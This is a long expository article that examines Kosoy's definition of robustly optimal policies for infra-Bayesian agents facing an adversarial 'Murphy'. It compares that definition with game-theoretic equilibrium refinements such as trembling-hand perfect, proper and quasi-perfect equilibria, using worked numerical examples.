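A richer list of laws removes some of these failures. If the observations alternate under one of the laws, always taking a has a regret of about 0.5 under that law, and always taking b has a regret of about 0.6.

A law does not have to describe the sequence exactly. Matolcsi returns to his square-free sequence, which here has q at every position not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1, and p elsewhere. Suppose the agent has a law under which every fourth and every ninth observation is p and Murphy is free to choose the rest. Murphy could then show q in two thirds of the turns. The square-free sequence has q in 6/π², about 61%, so he gives up about 0.059 per turn by producing it, but gains 0.1 if this tricks the agent into taking b. A policy that takes b in response to the sequence therefore has positive regret under this law.

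If a weaker law fixed only every fourth observation, Murphy would give up about 0.142 per turn to gain 0.1, and the same policy could have no regret. So an optimal policy can include a foolish response if the good luck that the laws don't explain is worth more than the response loses.

This suggests giving the agent laws about good luck in general, such as "the stove always burns, and the average loss from everything else is at most c per turn", for many values of c. Matolcsi considered this and found no workable version. A law about a fixed period, such as at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns, becomes false if the runs of good and bad observations keep getting longer.

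An average over the agent's whole life would have to include γ, and he argues that laws must not depend on γ. If they could, one law might be that the stove burns at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. At γ = 0.99, the agent has an effective lifespan of about 100 turns and would need 50 burns to test this law. Increasing γ would not help, because the number of burns would grow in proportion to the lifespan. If the limit were instead fixed at 10,000 burns, the test would take up a negligible part of the agent's life as γ approached 1.

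### Kosoy's reply

When Kosoy replied that a natural learning algorithm would leave the stove alone, she had in mind something like UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". UCB scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that action more often, and then takes the action with the highest score. The score is an optimistic estimate of the action's reward. If it is right, the agent has found the best action, and otherwise the agent learns something that lowers the estimate.

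Her thesis also describes Game UCB, an algorithm by O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband for zero-sum games with unknown payoffs. It estimates every payoff optimistically and plays the minimax strategy for the estimated game. Kosoy and Pathak's first algorithm works similarly. It keeps an estimate of which average outcomes each action allows, and usually takes the action with the best worst case according to that estimate.

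These algorithms don't respond specially to an alternating sequence or a lucky day. If p and q are equally likely whatever the agent does, the regret bound that Kosoy quotes for UCB implies that UCB takes b at most about 44,000 times in a million turns on average.

Kosoy's reply also depends on the algorithm following a "reasonable" optimal policy. In a bandit this condition is easy to meet, because the algorithm chooses one action at a time. Under ⊤, the worst case is 1 for a and 1.1 for b, so there is no tie.

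In a supra-POMDP, however, the algorithm chooses a whole policy, and π* and π′ are tied. If it happened to choose π′, it would take b after every p, even though no hypothesis gave it a reason to. Kosoy proposes adding noise, so that p sometimes appears whatever Murphy does and the extra 0.1 makes π′ worse than π*.

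## How do trembling hands rule out bad plans in game theory?

Kosoy borrowed the idea of adding noise from game theory, where Reinhard Selten used it in the 1970s to solve a similar problem. A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of one strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Like a policy, a strategy also specifies actions for situations that never arise. In an equilibrium, those actions can be almost anything, as long as they don't give another player a reason to bring those situations about.

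*Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) gives a simple example. Black can end the game at once and win 1 from White, or pass the move to White. White can then win 5 from Black or settle for a draw. In one Nash equilibrium, Black ends the game and White plans to settle for the draw. White's plan is foolish, but it doesn't reduce White's payoff because Black prefers winning 1 to a draw and never passes. If Black passes by mistake, White gets a draw instead of winning 5.

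In 1965, Selten first tried to fix this by requiring an equilibrium in every *subgame*, a part of the game that starts from a position both players can identify. White's plan fails this test. But suppose Black has two ways to pass and White cannot tell which one Black used. Then no subgame starts at White's move, so the foolish plan passes the test, even though the move that wins 5 is still White's best in both cases.

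Selten returned to the problem in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, a 1974 working paper that he published in a journal in 1975. He renamed his earlier concept "subgame perfect" and proposed a stricter one, in which every player has a small chance of making any mistake.

### Perfect equilibrium

In a *perturbed game*, each player must play every strategy with at least a small positive probability. A *perfect equilibrium* of the original game is a limit of Nash equilibria of perturbed games as all these minimum probabilities, or trembles, go to zero. Ganzfried (2022) points out in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* that the trembles can differ between strategies and shrink at different rates. An equilibrium is perfect if it is such a limit for at least one sequence of trembles.

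Lecture notes from KTH (2015), a university in Stockholm, include the following game. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9 | 0, 9 |
| B | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both players choose A and one in which both choose B. If the other player is certain to choose A, both actions give a payoff of 9, so there is no reason to switch. Suppose instead that players must choose each action with a probability of at least 0.01. Even against an opponent who chooses A as often as possible, A gives an expected payoff of 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, and B gives 8.91 + 0.01 = 8.92. Both players therefore choose B 99% of the time, and as the minimum probability goes to zero, their strategies converge to B. The equilibrium at B is the only perfect one. It protects players against each other's mistakes, but gives each a payoff of 1 instead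 of 9.

Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium if the players never forget what they have done and observed. Each perturbed game has an equilibrium, and because the set of strategies is compact, some sequence of these equilibria converges.

### Mistaken plans and mistaken moves

When a player moves more than once, a tremble can mean either picking the wrong plan for the whole game or slipping at a single move while carrying out the right plan. The *normal form* of a game is a table of complete plans, and the *extensive form* is a tree of moves. Selten considered the normal form inadequate for his purpose because it does not show which parts of a plan belong to which subgame. He instead imagined that a separate agent makes each decision, with the same payoff as the original player, and that each agent trembles independently.

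*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) illustrates the difference with a game in which only one player acts. The player can stay out and receive 1, or go in and then choose between a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0.

If trembling gives each move a probability of at least 0.01, going in yields a payoff of at most 0.99. The player therefore plans to stay out, and to take the good action if they go in by mistake. This is the only plan that remains optimal as the probability of trembling goes to zero.

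The result is different if the trembles apply to whole plans. "Go in and take the bad action" is the only plan with a payoff below 1, so it gets the minimum probability. The player can divide the remaining probability among the other plans in any way. "Go in and take the good action" and "stay out, but take the bad action if inside" therefore both survive, although trembles were meant to remove plans like the second. Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, note that perfection in the normal form does not always prevent bad play at points that the equilibrium never reaches.

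Trembling moves have their own drawback, because they can make players distrust themselves too much. In a game from *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019), one player can make a simple choice or hand it over to a second player. Both receive 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the first player errs 2% of the time and the second 1%, handing over yields an average of 0.99 and keeping the choice yields 0.98. Handing over remains better as both error rates shrink toward zero in proportion, so it is part of a perfect equilibrium in the extensive form. Yet the strategy of keeping the choice and getting it right *weakly dominates* handing over, meaning that it never does worse and does better whenever the second player errs.

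Eric van Damme proposed *quasi-perfect equilibrium* in 1984 to avoid this. Each player allows for others' mistakes and their own past ones, but chooses every move assuming they will make no mistakes later. The first player then keeps the choice. But in the game with one active player, going in and staying out are now equally good, so a quasi-perfect player may go in. Blume and Meier find this odd, because staying out secures the same payoff without risk. In their version, players consider their own future mistakes but treat them as infinitely less likely than everyone else's. Their version gives the sensible answer in both games.

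In a voting game by Jean-François Mertens, two players vote secretly on which of them should do an easy task, and both benefit if it is done right. If each votes for himself, chance decides, and if each votes for the other, an outsider does the task with no risk of error. A player who can rely on himself has nothing to lose by voting for himself. But a perturbed game assumes fixed error rates that both players know, and one player must be at least as likely to err as the other, so he votes for the other. Both players therefore never vote for themselves in an equilibrium with trembling moves, although they do so in the only quasi-perfect equilibrium.

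These conflicts depend on exact ties. For example, if staying out had a payoff of 0.999, a player with small enough trembles would go in. Blume and Meier report that for almost all payoffs, the perfect equilibria of the extensive form and the quasi-perfect equilibria are the same.

### When costly mistakes are rarer

Roger Myerson noticed that adding a bad option to a game can change which equilibria are perfect. Suppose two players each choose X, Y or Z. The game is symmetric, so the column player's payoffs are the same as the row player's with the roles swapped. The row player's payoffs are as follows.

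| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Z | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Without Z, the only perfect equilibrium has both players choosing X. Adding Z makes both players choosing Y a perfect equilibrium, even though Z is always the worst choice. If the other player intends Y but slips to X and to Z 1% of the time each, the expected payoff is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08 for X and −0.07 for Y, so Y is better. This equilibrium survives only because a mistake that lowers a player's payoff by 10 is as common as one that barely lowers it.

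Myerson's *proper equilibrium* rules this out by making costlier mistakes much rarer. Every strategy must still have a positive probability. But if strategy s pays less than strategy s′ against what the others are doing, then

probability of s ≤ ε × probability of s′.

A proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as ε goes to zero. With ε = 0.01, a player who intends Y slips to Z at most a hundredth as often as to X. The risk of meeting Z then no longer outweighs the advantage of X, so only the equilibrium at X is proper. In *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978), Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that every proper equilibrium is perfect.

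A variant of matching pennies shows how much the extra condition can matter. One player hides a penny heads up or tails up. The other can win it by guessing correctly, or can just grab it. Grabbing always works, so the guesser grabs in every Nash equilibrium, and the hider loses the penny whichever way it lies. The hider is like an agent whose optimal policies are tied, because every way of hiding the penny has the same worst case.

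Trembling-hand perfection doesn't break the tie between the hider's strategies. If the guesser slips and guesses heads or tails with a probability of 0.01 each, the hider loses the penny 99% of the time whichever side is up. Every way of hiding it therefore remains optimal, so always hiding it heads up and choosing the side by a coin toss are both perfect.

Properness leaves only the coin toss. If the hider chose heads more than half the time, guessing tails would be a worse mistake than guessing heads, so the guesser would guess tails far less often than heads. The hider would then do better with tails, so choosing heads would be a mistake and the hider could do it only rarely. This contradicts the assumption that the hider usually chooses heads. The same argument rules out choosing tails more than half the time.

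### Surviving every tremble

A perfect equilibrium only has to be robust to one sequence of trembles, and there may be no reason to expect that particular sequence. In 1981, Akira Okada proposed a stricter condition, *strict perfection*. An equilibrium is strictly perfect if, for every sequence of perturbed games whose trembles shrink to zero, some sequence of those games' equilibria converges to it.

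The penny game has no strictly perfect equilibrium. In any perturbed game, the guesser does better by grabbing than by guessing, so they guess heads or tails only by mistake, each with its minimum probability. If the minimum for heads is twice the minimum for tails, the hider's only best choice is tails, so in the limit the penny is always tails up. If the minimums are reversed, it is always heads up. No way of hiding the penny is the limit in both cases, not even the coin toss, which is the only proper choice.

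Other researchers selected sets of equilibria instead of requiring a single one. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1994), a survey of the field, counts "stable" equilibria among the main refinements. In Kohlberg and Mertens's 1986 version, a stable set is a minimal closed set of equilibria such that every slightly perturbed game has an equilibrium close to some member. In the penny game, this set consists of always heads and always tails, without the coin toss. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) requires each selected set to include a strategy profile equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium. It also requires that embedding a game in a larger one not change the solution if the players' strategies and payoffs stay the same.

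### Zero-sum games

The contest with Murphy is a two-player zero-sum game. In a finite game of this kind, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each strategy is minimax optimal, so an equilibrium refinement is a way of choosing among optimal strategies.

Ganzfried (2019) notes in *Mistakes in Games* that the perfect equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are those in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. He illustrates weak dominance with rock-paper-scissors and an added move, Q. For the first player, Q has the same payoffs as rock, except that it loses 1 against the opponent's Q, where rock would draw. The first player can guarantee an average of 0, which is optimal, by mixing rock, paper and scissors equally or by mixing paper, scissors and Q equally. But if the opponent plays Q by mistake, the mixture with rock averages 1/3 and the mixture with Q averages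 0, so any chance of that mistake, however small, makes the mixture with rock better.

The link between trembles and dominance has a short proof, which also works for two-player games that are not zero-sum:

- A weakly dominated strategy is never a best response when the opponent plays everything with positive probability, because the better strategy has an advantage in at least one case and is never behind.
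- An undominated strategy x is a best response to at least one strategy z in which the opponent plays everything with positive probability. If x is also a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy y, it is a best response to every mixture of y and z, since expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities. With less and less of z in the mixture, this gives a sequence of vanishing trembles that x survives.

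The equivalence applies only to complete plans. Farina and Sandholm point out that avoiding dominated plans does not guarantee good play at every decision, nor does good play at every decision guarantee that a plan is undominated. For example, a player may avoid dominated plans and still respond foolishly to a mistake somewhere in the game tree.

To prevent this in a game with several moves, the trembles have to reach the whole tree in the right proportions. Farina and Sandholm show that giving every sequence of a player's moves the same minimum probability ε can fail to do this. In their example, the first player can take a payoff of 2 or go on by mistake. The second player then either ends the game with 0 for both or lets the first player choose between winning 1 and losing 2. The first player wants to go on as rarely as possible, so they do it just often enough to give each of these two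 later choices its minimum probability. As a result, they split the choices evenly and lose 2 half the time they have to choose, when they could win 1. Reducing ε makes going on rarer but doesn't change the even split, so the bad play remains in the limit.

Miltersen and Sørensen solved the problem by setting the minimum probability to ε for one move, ε² for a sequence of two, ε³ for three, and so on. A player who has continued by mistake can then make the better choice nearly all the time. As ε shrinks to zero, the limits of these perturbed games' equilibria are quasi-perfect equilibria.

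### When only the opponent trembles

A computer program that plays poker may have to deal with its opponent's mistakes without making any of its own. Farina and Sandholm defined *one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium* for this case, in which only the opponent trembles. The program plays a best response to an opponent who makes every possible mistake with some positive probability, and the equilibrium is the limit as those probabilities go to zero. They proved that every two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall has such an equilibrium, and that it is always a Nash equilibrium. Of the refinements described here, this one is closest to Kosoy's proposal, which adds noise to the agent's hypothesis but not to the agent's own actions.

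A player who never trembles can still have bad plans for situations that only its own mistakes could produce. In the game with one active player, a strategy of staying out but taking the bad action if inside would pass the one-sided test, because the player never goes in. If the player carries out its strategy without error, such a plan does no harm.

The one-sided test is also unsuitable for games that are not zero-sum, because a player in such a game can threaten to hurt both sides. Suppose White threatens to make both players lose 1 if Black passes the move, although White could then choose an outcome in which both win 1. If Black sometimes passes by mistake, White has to choose the better outcome, and the threat disappears. If only White trembles, Black never passes, so the threat can remain. White could not make this threat in a zero-sum game, because no outcome hurts both players.

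In Farina and Sandholm's tests, the one-sided equilibrium was usually the fastest to compute. They used three versions of Leduc poker, a simplified game for research. For the first player in the largest version, the one-sided equilibrium took 8 seconds, an ordinary quasi-perfect equilibrium took 43, and a perfect equilibrium of the extensive form took 96. They also tried part of a hand from the match in which the program Libratus beat professional poker players. Its game tree has more than 21 million endings, and the one-sided method solved it for both players in less than 20 minutes each. The quasi-perfect method worked for only one player, and the extensive-form perfect method failed for both because of numerical errors.

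Farina and Sandholm then tested the one-sided strategies against unfinished strategies from a self-learning algorithm. The one-sided strategies mostly earned more than Nash equilibrium strategies from two commercial solvers, but the solvers' strategies sometimes did better in liar's dice. A solver can find a good strategy by luck. Farina and Sandholm call the experiment a first smoke test and make no claim about human opponents.

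Ganzfried (2022) argues that even one-sided trembles assume too many mistakes. A player who has seen an opponent make an irrational bet has no reason to expect every other mistake as well. Ganzfried's *observable perfect equilibrium* therefore requires a tremble only on moves that the player has observed. In a simplified version of no-limit poker, it selects a single equilibrium, while the older concepts allow a continuum of equilibria.

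### Which refinements can a computer find?

For two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, all the main refinements have algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree. The table gives the years of the results listed in Ganzfried's 2026 paper, including his own.

| Equilibrium | Mistakes considered | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, normal form | Whole plans | 2006 |
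| Proper, normal form | Whole plans, with costlier ones rarer | 2008 |
| Quasi-perfect | Moves, except one's own future ones | 2010 |
| Perfect, extensive form | All moves | 2017 |
| One-sided quasi-perfect | The opponent's moves | 2021 |
| Observable perfect | Moves the opponent has visibly made | 2023 |
| Proper, extensive form | All moves, with costlier ones rarer | 2026 |

Ganzfried's new result concerns proper equilibrium when players tremble separately at each decision. If a decision has three actions of different value, his perturbed game gives them probabilities in the proportions 1, ε and ε², from best to worst. The algorithm solves this game with formulas that hold for every small enough ε, then finds their limit as ε approaches zero.

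The algorithm computes ratios of probabilities before it takes the limit, which matters at decisions that are almost never reached. In the game with one active player, the probability of going in is ε/(1 + ε), and the probability of going in and taking the good action is ε/(1 + ε)². At ε = 0.01 these are about 0.0099 and 0.0098. Both go to zero as ε does, so their limits alone don't determine what the player does inside. Their ratio is the probability of taking the good action after going in. It equals 1/(1 + ε), which goes to 1, so in the limit the player takes the good action.

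The paper is a preprint, and Ganzfried credits ChatGPT with a substantial role in developing the main theorem and its proof. He has not yet built an efficient implementation. Even a polynomial algorithm would be slow for an agent that plays for many turns, because the game tree grows exponentially.

Without the zero-sum structure, the problem is harder, but mostly no harder than finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) summarise the known results in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*. For two players with arbitrary payoffs, finding the refinements is in PPAD, a class of problems for which no polynomial algorithm is known. With three players, just checking whether a given equilibrium is perfect is NP-hard, even when all the players have the same payoffs. The paper also shows that in three-player games, the tremble may have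 to be doubly exponentially small, on the order of 1/2^(2ⁿ), to get close to a perfect equilibrium.

### Trembles of unknown probability

In all these definitions, players know how likely each mistake is. A player who reasons about worst cases may not want to assume that. *Trembles in extensive games with ambiguity averse players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) combines Selten's trembles with Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin preferences. Its players consider a set of probability distributions over the possible slight mistakes. The paper proposes three definitions of equilibrium for such players, and the 2013 working paper includes an existence proof.

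The penny game can show what such a set might change. Suppose the hider knows that the guesser will slip and guess 2% of the time, but not how often the guess will be heads. If the hider always places the penny heads up, the worst case is that every guess is heads, and the hider never keeps the penny. A hider who tosses a coin keeps it 1% of the time whatever the guesses are. The coin toss is therefore the only choice with the best worst case, and this stays true as the 2% shrinks to zero. Under these assumptions, not knowing how often the guess will be heads leads the hider to the same choice as Myerson's assumption about the cost of trembles.

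In the related approach of Stauber's *Irrationality and ambiguity in extensive games* (2017), a departure from equilibrium reveals that a player is irrational. The other players then consider a set of strategies that this player might follow, instead of a single strategy with occasional slips.

Under Kuhn's theorem, it makes no difference whether players who maximise expected utility and never forget pick a plan at random before the game or randomise at each decision. This equivalence can fail for players who consider a set of distributions. *A note on Kuhn's Theorem with ambiguity averse players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) gives an example in which players follow the maxmin rule and update every distribution in their set by Bayes' rule.

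## What is a robustly optimal policy, and which noise defines it?

Kosoy defines a robustly optimal policy as "the limit of policies optimal for this ultra-POMDP with added noise", where "ultra-POMDP" is her older name for a supra-POMDP. She compares this to trembling-hand equilibrium but doesn't explain it further. She doesn't specify whether the noise disturbs single turns or replaces the whole environment, how likely each disturbance is, or whether a policy has to be a limit for one kind of noise or for every kind. Kosoy's agent makes no mistakes of its own, unlike the players in Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*.

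### Noise in every turn

The simplest reading adds noise to every transition. In a supra-POMDP with finitely many states, Murphy picks a distribution θ for the next state from a credal set. With noise of size ε, the next state comes from θ with probability 1 − ε, and from the uniform distribution u over all states with probability ε. Each θ in the credal set therefore becomes

(1 − ε)θ + εu.

The new distributions again form a closed convex set, so the noisy model is also a supra-POMDP. A policy is robustly optimal if, for some sequence of noise levels going to zero, it is the limit of policies that are optimal at those levels. Convergence means that the action probabilities converge after every history.

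Such limits always exist if there are finitely many actions and observations. We can then list the histories, and any sequence of policies has a subsequence whose action probabilities converge after the first history on the list. That subsequence has a further subsequence that also converges after the second history, and so on. If we take the first policy from the first subsequence, the second from the second, and so on, we get a sequence that converges after every history.

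The limits are also optimal for the original law. To see this, compare a run of the noisy model with a run of the original in which Murphy makes the same choices. The two can differ only after noise has replaced a transition. Counting turns from 0, this has happened by turn t with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ⁺¹. If the losses in a turn span a range of M, then adding the noise changes the worst-case loss of any policy by at most

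Mε / (1 − γ + γε).

In the example with observations p and q, M is 1.1, so at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001 the change is at most about 0.011. Small changes to a policy also have small effects in every environment, because of discounting.

Let π be a limit of policies π₁, π₂, … that are optimal for shrinking noise levels, and let ρ be any other policy. At each noise level, the optimal policy has a worst-case loss no greater than ρ's. As the noise goes to zero, the two losses approach E_Λ(π) and E_Λ(ρ), so E_Λ(π) cannot exceed E_Λ(ρ). This holds for every ρ, so π is also optimal without noise, and adding noise of this kind can only narrow the choice among policies that were already optimal.

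In this argument, γ stays fixed while ε goes to zero, and the order matters. Suppose an agent is in either Heaven, with a loss of 0 per turn, or Hell, with a loss of 1, and can leave only through uniform noise over these two states. An agent starting in Hell expects a total loss that is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γε) higher than if it started in Heaven. With ε = 0.01, the gap is about 0.92 at γ = 0.9 but only about 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. If γ went to 1 first, the noise would free the agent early in its life and the trap would no longer matter. The noise therefore has to be small compared with 1 − γ.

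### The example under maximal ignorance

This noise breaks the tie between π*, which always takes a, and π′, which takes b right after every p. Under maximal ignorance, the states are just the observations p and q, and Murphy can choose any distribution over them. With noise, the chance of q in each turn must lie between ε/2 and 1 − ε/2. Both policies lose most when q is as likely as possible, which makes the expected discounted share of turns with p equal to ε/2. The worst-case losses are then:

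- π*: 1 − ε/2
- π′: 1 − ε/2 + 0.05γε

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, π* loses 0.95 and π′ loses 0.9545.

Kosoy states without proof that π* is the only robustly optimal policy under maximal ignorance. For this kind of noise, a short argument nearly confirms it. If Murphy makes q as likely as possible in every turn, any policy has an expected loss of

1 − ε/2 + 0.1 × the expected discounted share of turns with b.

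Always taking *a* guarantees a loss of at most 1 − ε/2, so an optimal policy must take *b* with probability zero against this Murphy. Noise gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability, so an optimal policy takes *a* after every history in which it has taken only *a*. This is true for every positive ε, so it is also true of the limit.

There are 1,024 such histories of ten turns, and without noise the minimax rule fixed the next action after only one of them.

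All the other histories contain a b, so an agent that follows its policy never reaches them, even when the environment is noisy, and its plans for them are never tested. For example, a policy that takes a in every turn, but would take b forever if it had ever taken b, is also robustly optimal. Kosoy's claim is therefore correct except for plans that apply only after the agent's own deviations.

Such plans do no harm if the agent never deviates. If it might deviate, the definition could also include a small chance of error in its actions, as Blume and Meier do for their players. In this example, any positive chance of error makes action a the only optimal choice after every history.

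At γ = 0.9, the noise gives π* an advantage over π′ of only 0.045ε, or 0.000045 when ε is 0.001. A computer that finds policies only to within 0.0001 of the optimal value could therefore return π′ at this noise level. If its error shrank no faster than ε, the computer could keep returning π′ as ε goes to zero. The definition works only with exact optimization, or with errors that become negligible compared with ε.

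### One draw for the whole environment

In a second reading, chance intervenes only once. With probability 1 − ε, Murphy picks the environment as before. With probability ε, the environment comes from a fixed distribution ν over environments. This distribution has *full support*, which here means that every finite pattern of responses has some chance of occurring. The agent does not learn which of the two has happened. The worst-case loss of a policy π is then

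(1 − ε) · E_Λ(π) + ε · (the expected loss of π under ν).

This is the same formula as for an infra-Bayesian agent with a prior over two laws, one of which is ν. As ε goes to zero, any limit of the policies that are optimal with noise is optimal for Λ and has the lowest expected loss under ν among such policies. This is because a policy that is optimal with noise cannot have a smaller first term than a policy that is optimal for Λ alone, so its second term must be at least as small. This remains true in the limit.

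The agent now learns much more from seeing p. Under maximal ignorance, Murphy does the most harm by always showing q, so an agent that sees p can conclude that the environment came from ν and will stay that way. With noise in every turn, the agent learns only that a slip has just occurred, and Murphy regains control in the next turn with probability 1 − ε.

Suppose that under ν the chance of p is 0.9 if the agent takes b right after seeing p, and 0.1 otherwise. After a p, taking b adds 0.1 to the loss but makes another p much more likely. After a q, taking b has no benefit. The best policy under ν is therefore π′, which is also optimal for maximal ignorance. Since π′ minimizes both terms of the formula, it is optimal for every ε and robustly optimal in this second sense. π* is not robustly optimal in this sense, because its expected loss under ν is higher (0.9, compared with 0.675 for π′,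 at γ = 0.9).

The two kinds of noise therefore rank the policies in opposite orders. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the worst-case losses are as follows.

| Noise | π* | π′ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, in every turn | 0.95 | 0.9545 |
| One draw from ν | 0.99 | 0.9675 |

The single draw doesn't always favour π′. If p and q under ν came from fair coin tosses, b would never help and π* would again do better than π′.

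But for any deterministic policy that is optimal for maximal ignorance, however wasteful, some choice of ν makes it robustly optimal. Let ν reward following the policy. If the policy prescribes a and the agent takes it, the chance of p is 0.8. If the policy prescribes b and the agent takes it, the chance is 0.9. If the agent deviates, the chance is 0.1. Following the policy then has an expected loss of 0.2 in every turn, and deviating has one of at least 0.9. The policy is the best one under ν, so it is robustly optimal. A definition that allows any ν therefore excludes none of these policies, including the one that saves up credit for later uses of b.

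Noise in every turn is much harder to exploit in this way. Suppose this noise also favours p when the agent takes b. As long as Murphy regains control after each slip, taking b can reduce the loss by at most ε in that turn and in each later turn, before discounting. With discounting, these reductions add up to at most ε/(1 − γ), while b immediately adds 0.1 to the loss. So b increases the total loss when ε is below 0.1 · (1 − γ), which is 0.01 at γ = 0.9. In the limit as ε goes to 0, the agent therefore takes a, whichever full-support distribution replaces u.

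Game theorists found a similar contrast. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, study games in which chance picks one of several "versions" before play begins, almost always the original one. In their first example, one player can end the game or pass the move to another, whose planned reply would be a mistake in the original game. A rare second version has different payoffs, and only the first player learns at the start which version they are in. The first player ends the original game at once and passes the move only in the second version. So if the second player gets to move, they can be certain they are in the second version, even though it was unlikely at the start, and the planned reply is best there.

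One way to test whether an equilibrium is robust is to check whether it is a limit of *strict* equilibria of nearby games, meaning equilibria in which every player's strategy is the only best reply. If players can be unsure of their own payoffs and believe that others know more about them, every Nash equilibrium without randomization passes this test. There are then no grounds for using subgame perfection or its successors to reject any of them. Some equilibria fail the test if each player's extra information concerns only that player's own payoffs and is independent of what the others know.

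### Two descriptions of one law

The law does not determine which kind of noise to use, because different supra-POMDPs can describe the same law. The equivalence theorem in *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* gives translations between laws and supra-POMDPs in both directions.

The translation from a supra-POMDP to a law uses *copolicies*, which are Murphy's counterpart to the agent's policies. A copolicy specifies a distribution for the starting state from its credal set. After every sequence of states and actions, it also specifies a distribution for the next state from the credal set for the current state and action. The agent sees only the observations, so to the agent each copolicy is an environment. These environments generate a law. *Proofs Theorems 6 8 Propositions 2 3* had already proved a version of this direction as Theorem 6.

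The other translation is Gelb's construction, in which each state pairs an allowed environment μ with a history h, and Murphy chooses only at the start. After that, μ stays fixed. Each step adds the agent's action and the next observation to h, and μ determines the probabilities of that observation.

Translating a law into a supra-POMDP and back returns the original law because a copolicy in the constructed process can only pick a mixture of allowed environments. The set of allowed environments is convex and closed, so it already contains these mixtures.

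A round trip that starts from a supra-POMDP can produce a different one. For example, maximal ignorance can be described with two states, p and q, where Murphy chooses on every turn. The construction replaces this description with a process with infinitely many states, where Murphy chooses once. Without noise, each policy has the same worst-case loss in both descriptions.

This equivalence fails when the transitions are noisy. In the two-state description, a slip changes one observation, and only π* remains optimal, up to differences in what a policy plans after the agent's own deviations. In the constructed process, a slip moves the process to a different pair, which contains a new environment. Murphy has already made his only choice, so the new environment stays in place until the next slip.

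The constructed process has infinitely many histories, so there is no uniform distribution over its states, and the modeller has to choose the weights. Suppose that, after a slip, the new environment behaves like ν in the example where taking b after p tends to produce another p. Murphy shows only q until the first slip, so once the agent sees p, it knows that Murphy's environment has been replaced and that b is worth taking. π′ is therefore optimal at every noise level. The same law selects π* in one description and π′ in the other, even though noise is added to the transitions in both.

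Robust optimality is therefore a property of a description of a law. Kosoy defines it for ultra-POMDPs, which fits this result, but then applies it to maximal ignorance without specifying a description. Her claim about π* fits the two-state description, which is probably the one she had in mind.

One could try to avoid the problem by adding noise to the law directly, mixing every allowed environment's response to each history with the uniform distribution over observations. This requires no states, and under maximal ignorance it again selects π*. But it can leave Murphy unconstrained by the law after some histories. According to *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, an environment is compatible with a law if, for every policy, the resulting distribution over complete histories is one that the law allows. This doesn't limit what the environment would do after a history that it never produces,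 and the noise can make such histories occur.

Suppose the law is that every second observation is p. If noise produces a q on one of those turns, no allowed environment could have produced the resulting history. The allowed environments can therefore respond to it in any way, so Murphy can show q from then on. If the description's states instead record whether the turn is odd or even, Murphy must still follow the law after the slip. An agent planning for the first kind of noise would stop relying on the law after one wrong observation, while an agent planning for the second would keep relying on it.

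### When the weights decide

Even in a single-turn problem, the result can depend on how likely the noise makes each observation. Suppose a hiker can carry either sunscreen or an umbrella, and Murphy can choose any weather. The losses are as follows.

| | Sun | Drizzle | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunscreen | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Umbrella | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Murphy sends a storm, so both choices have a worst-case loss of 1. Now let chance decide the weather with probability ε, with weights s for sun, d for drizzle and t for storm. The worst-case losses become:

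- sunscreen: 1 − ε + ε(0.5d + t)
- umbrella: 1 − ε + ε(0.5s + t)

Sunscreen is better if s is greater than d, and the umbrella is better if d is greater than s. The size of ε affects how much better one choice is but not which one is better, so the better choice still depends on the weights as the noise goes to zero.

Uniform noise leaves the tie in place. But suppose the hiker logs windy and calm sunny days as separate observations. There are now four observations, so uniform noise gives sun a total weight of 1/2 and drizzle 1/4. Sunscreen becomes the only robustly optimal choice, even though wind has no effect on the losses. Uniform noise is therefore neutral only relative to a particular list of observations.

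Both choices are robustly optimal if a policy needs to survive only one set of weights, but if it must survive every set, neither choice is, nor is any random choice between them. The same thing happened with Okada's strict perfection in the penny game.

*Refinements and Higher Order Beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) uses this distinction to organise game theory's equilibrium refinements. It replaces trembles with a small chance that a player is a committed type, who always takes one particular action. All other players have the usual payoffs and never make mistakes. If the players' types are independent and every committed type has some chance of occurring, Selten's perfect equilibria are exactly those that survive at least one sequence of shrinking chances. Okada's strictly perfect equilibria are those that survive all sequences with independent types.

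If the types can be correlated, the first test becomes much weaker and accepts every correlated equilibrium that avoids weakly dominated actions. In a correlated equilibrium, players can coordinate through private signals, so their choices need not be independent. In Kosoy's setting, the corresponding correlation would be between turns. Slips in separate turns are independent, but all later observations are correlated because they depend on a single draw of the environment.

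### Should good decisions need trembles?

Some critics reject trembles altogether. According to Kajii and Morris, David Kreps and others objected that the theory gives no reason for the trembles. In this view, a complete theory would explain why a player might do something unexpected.

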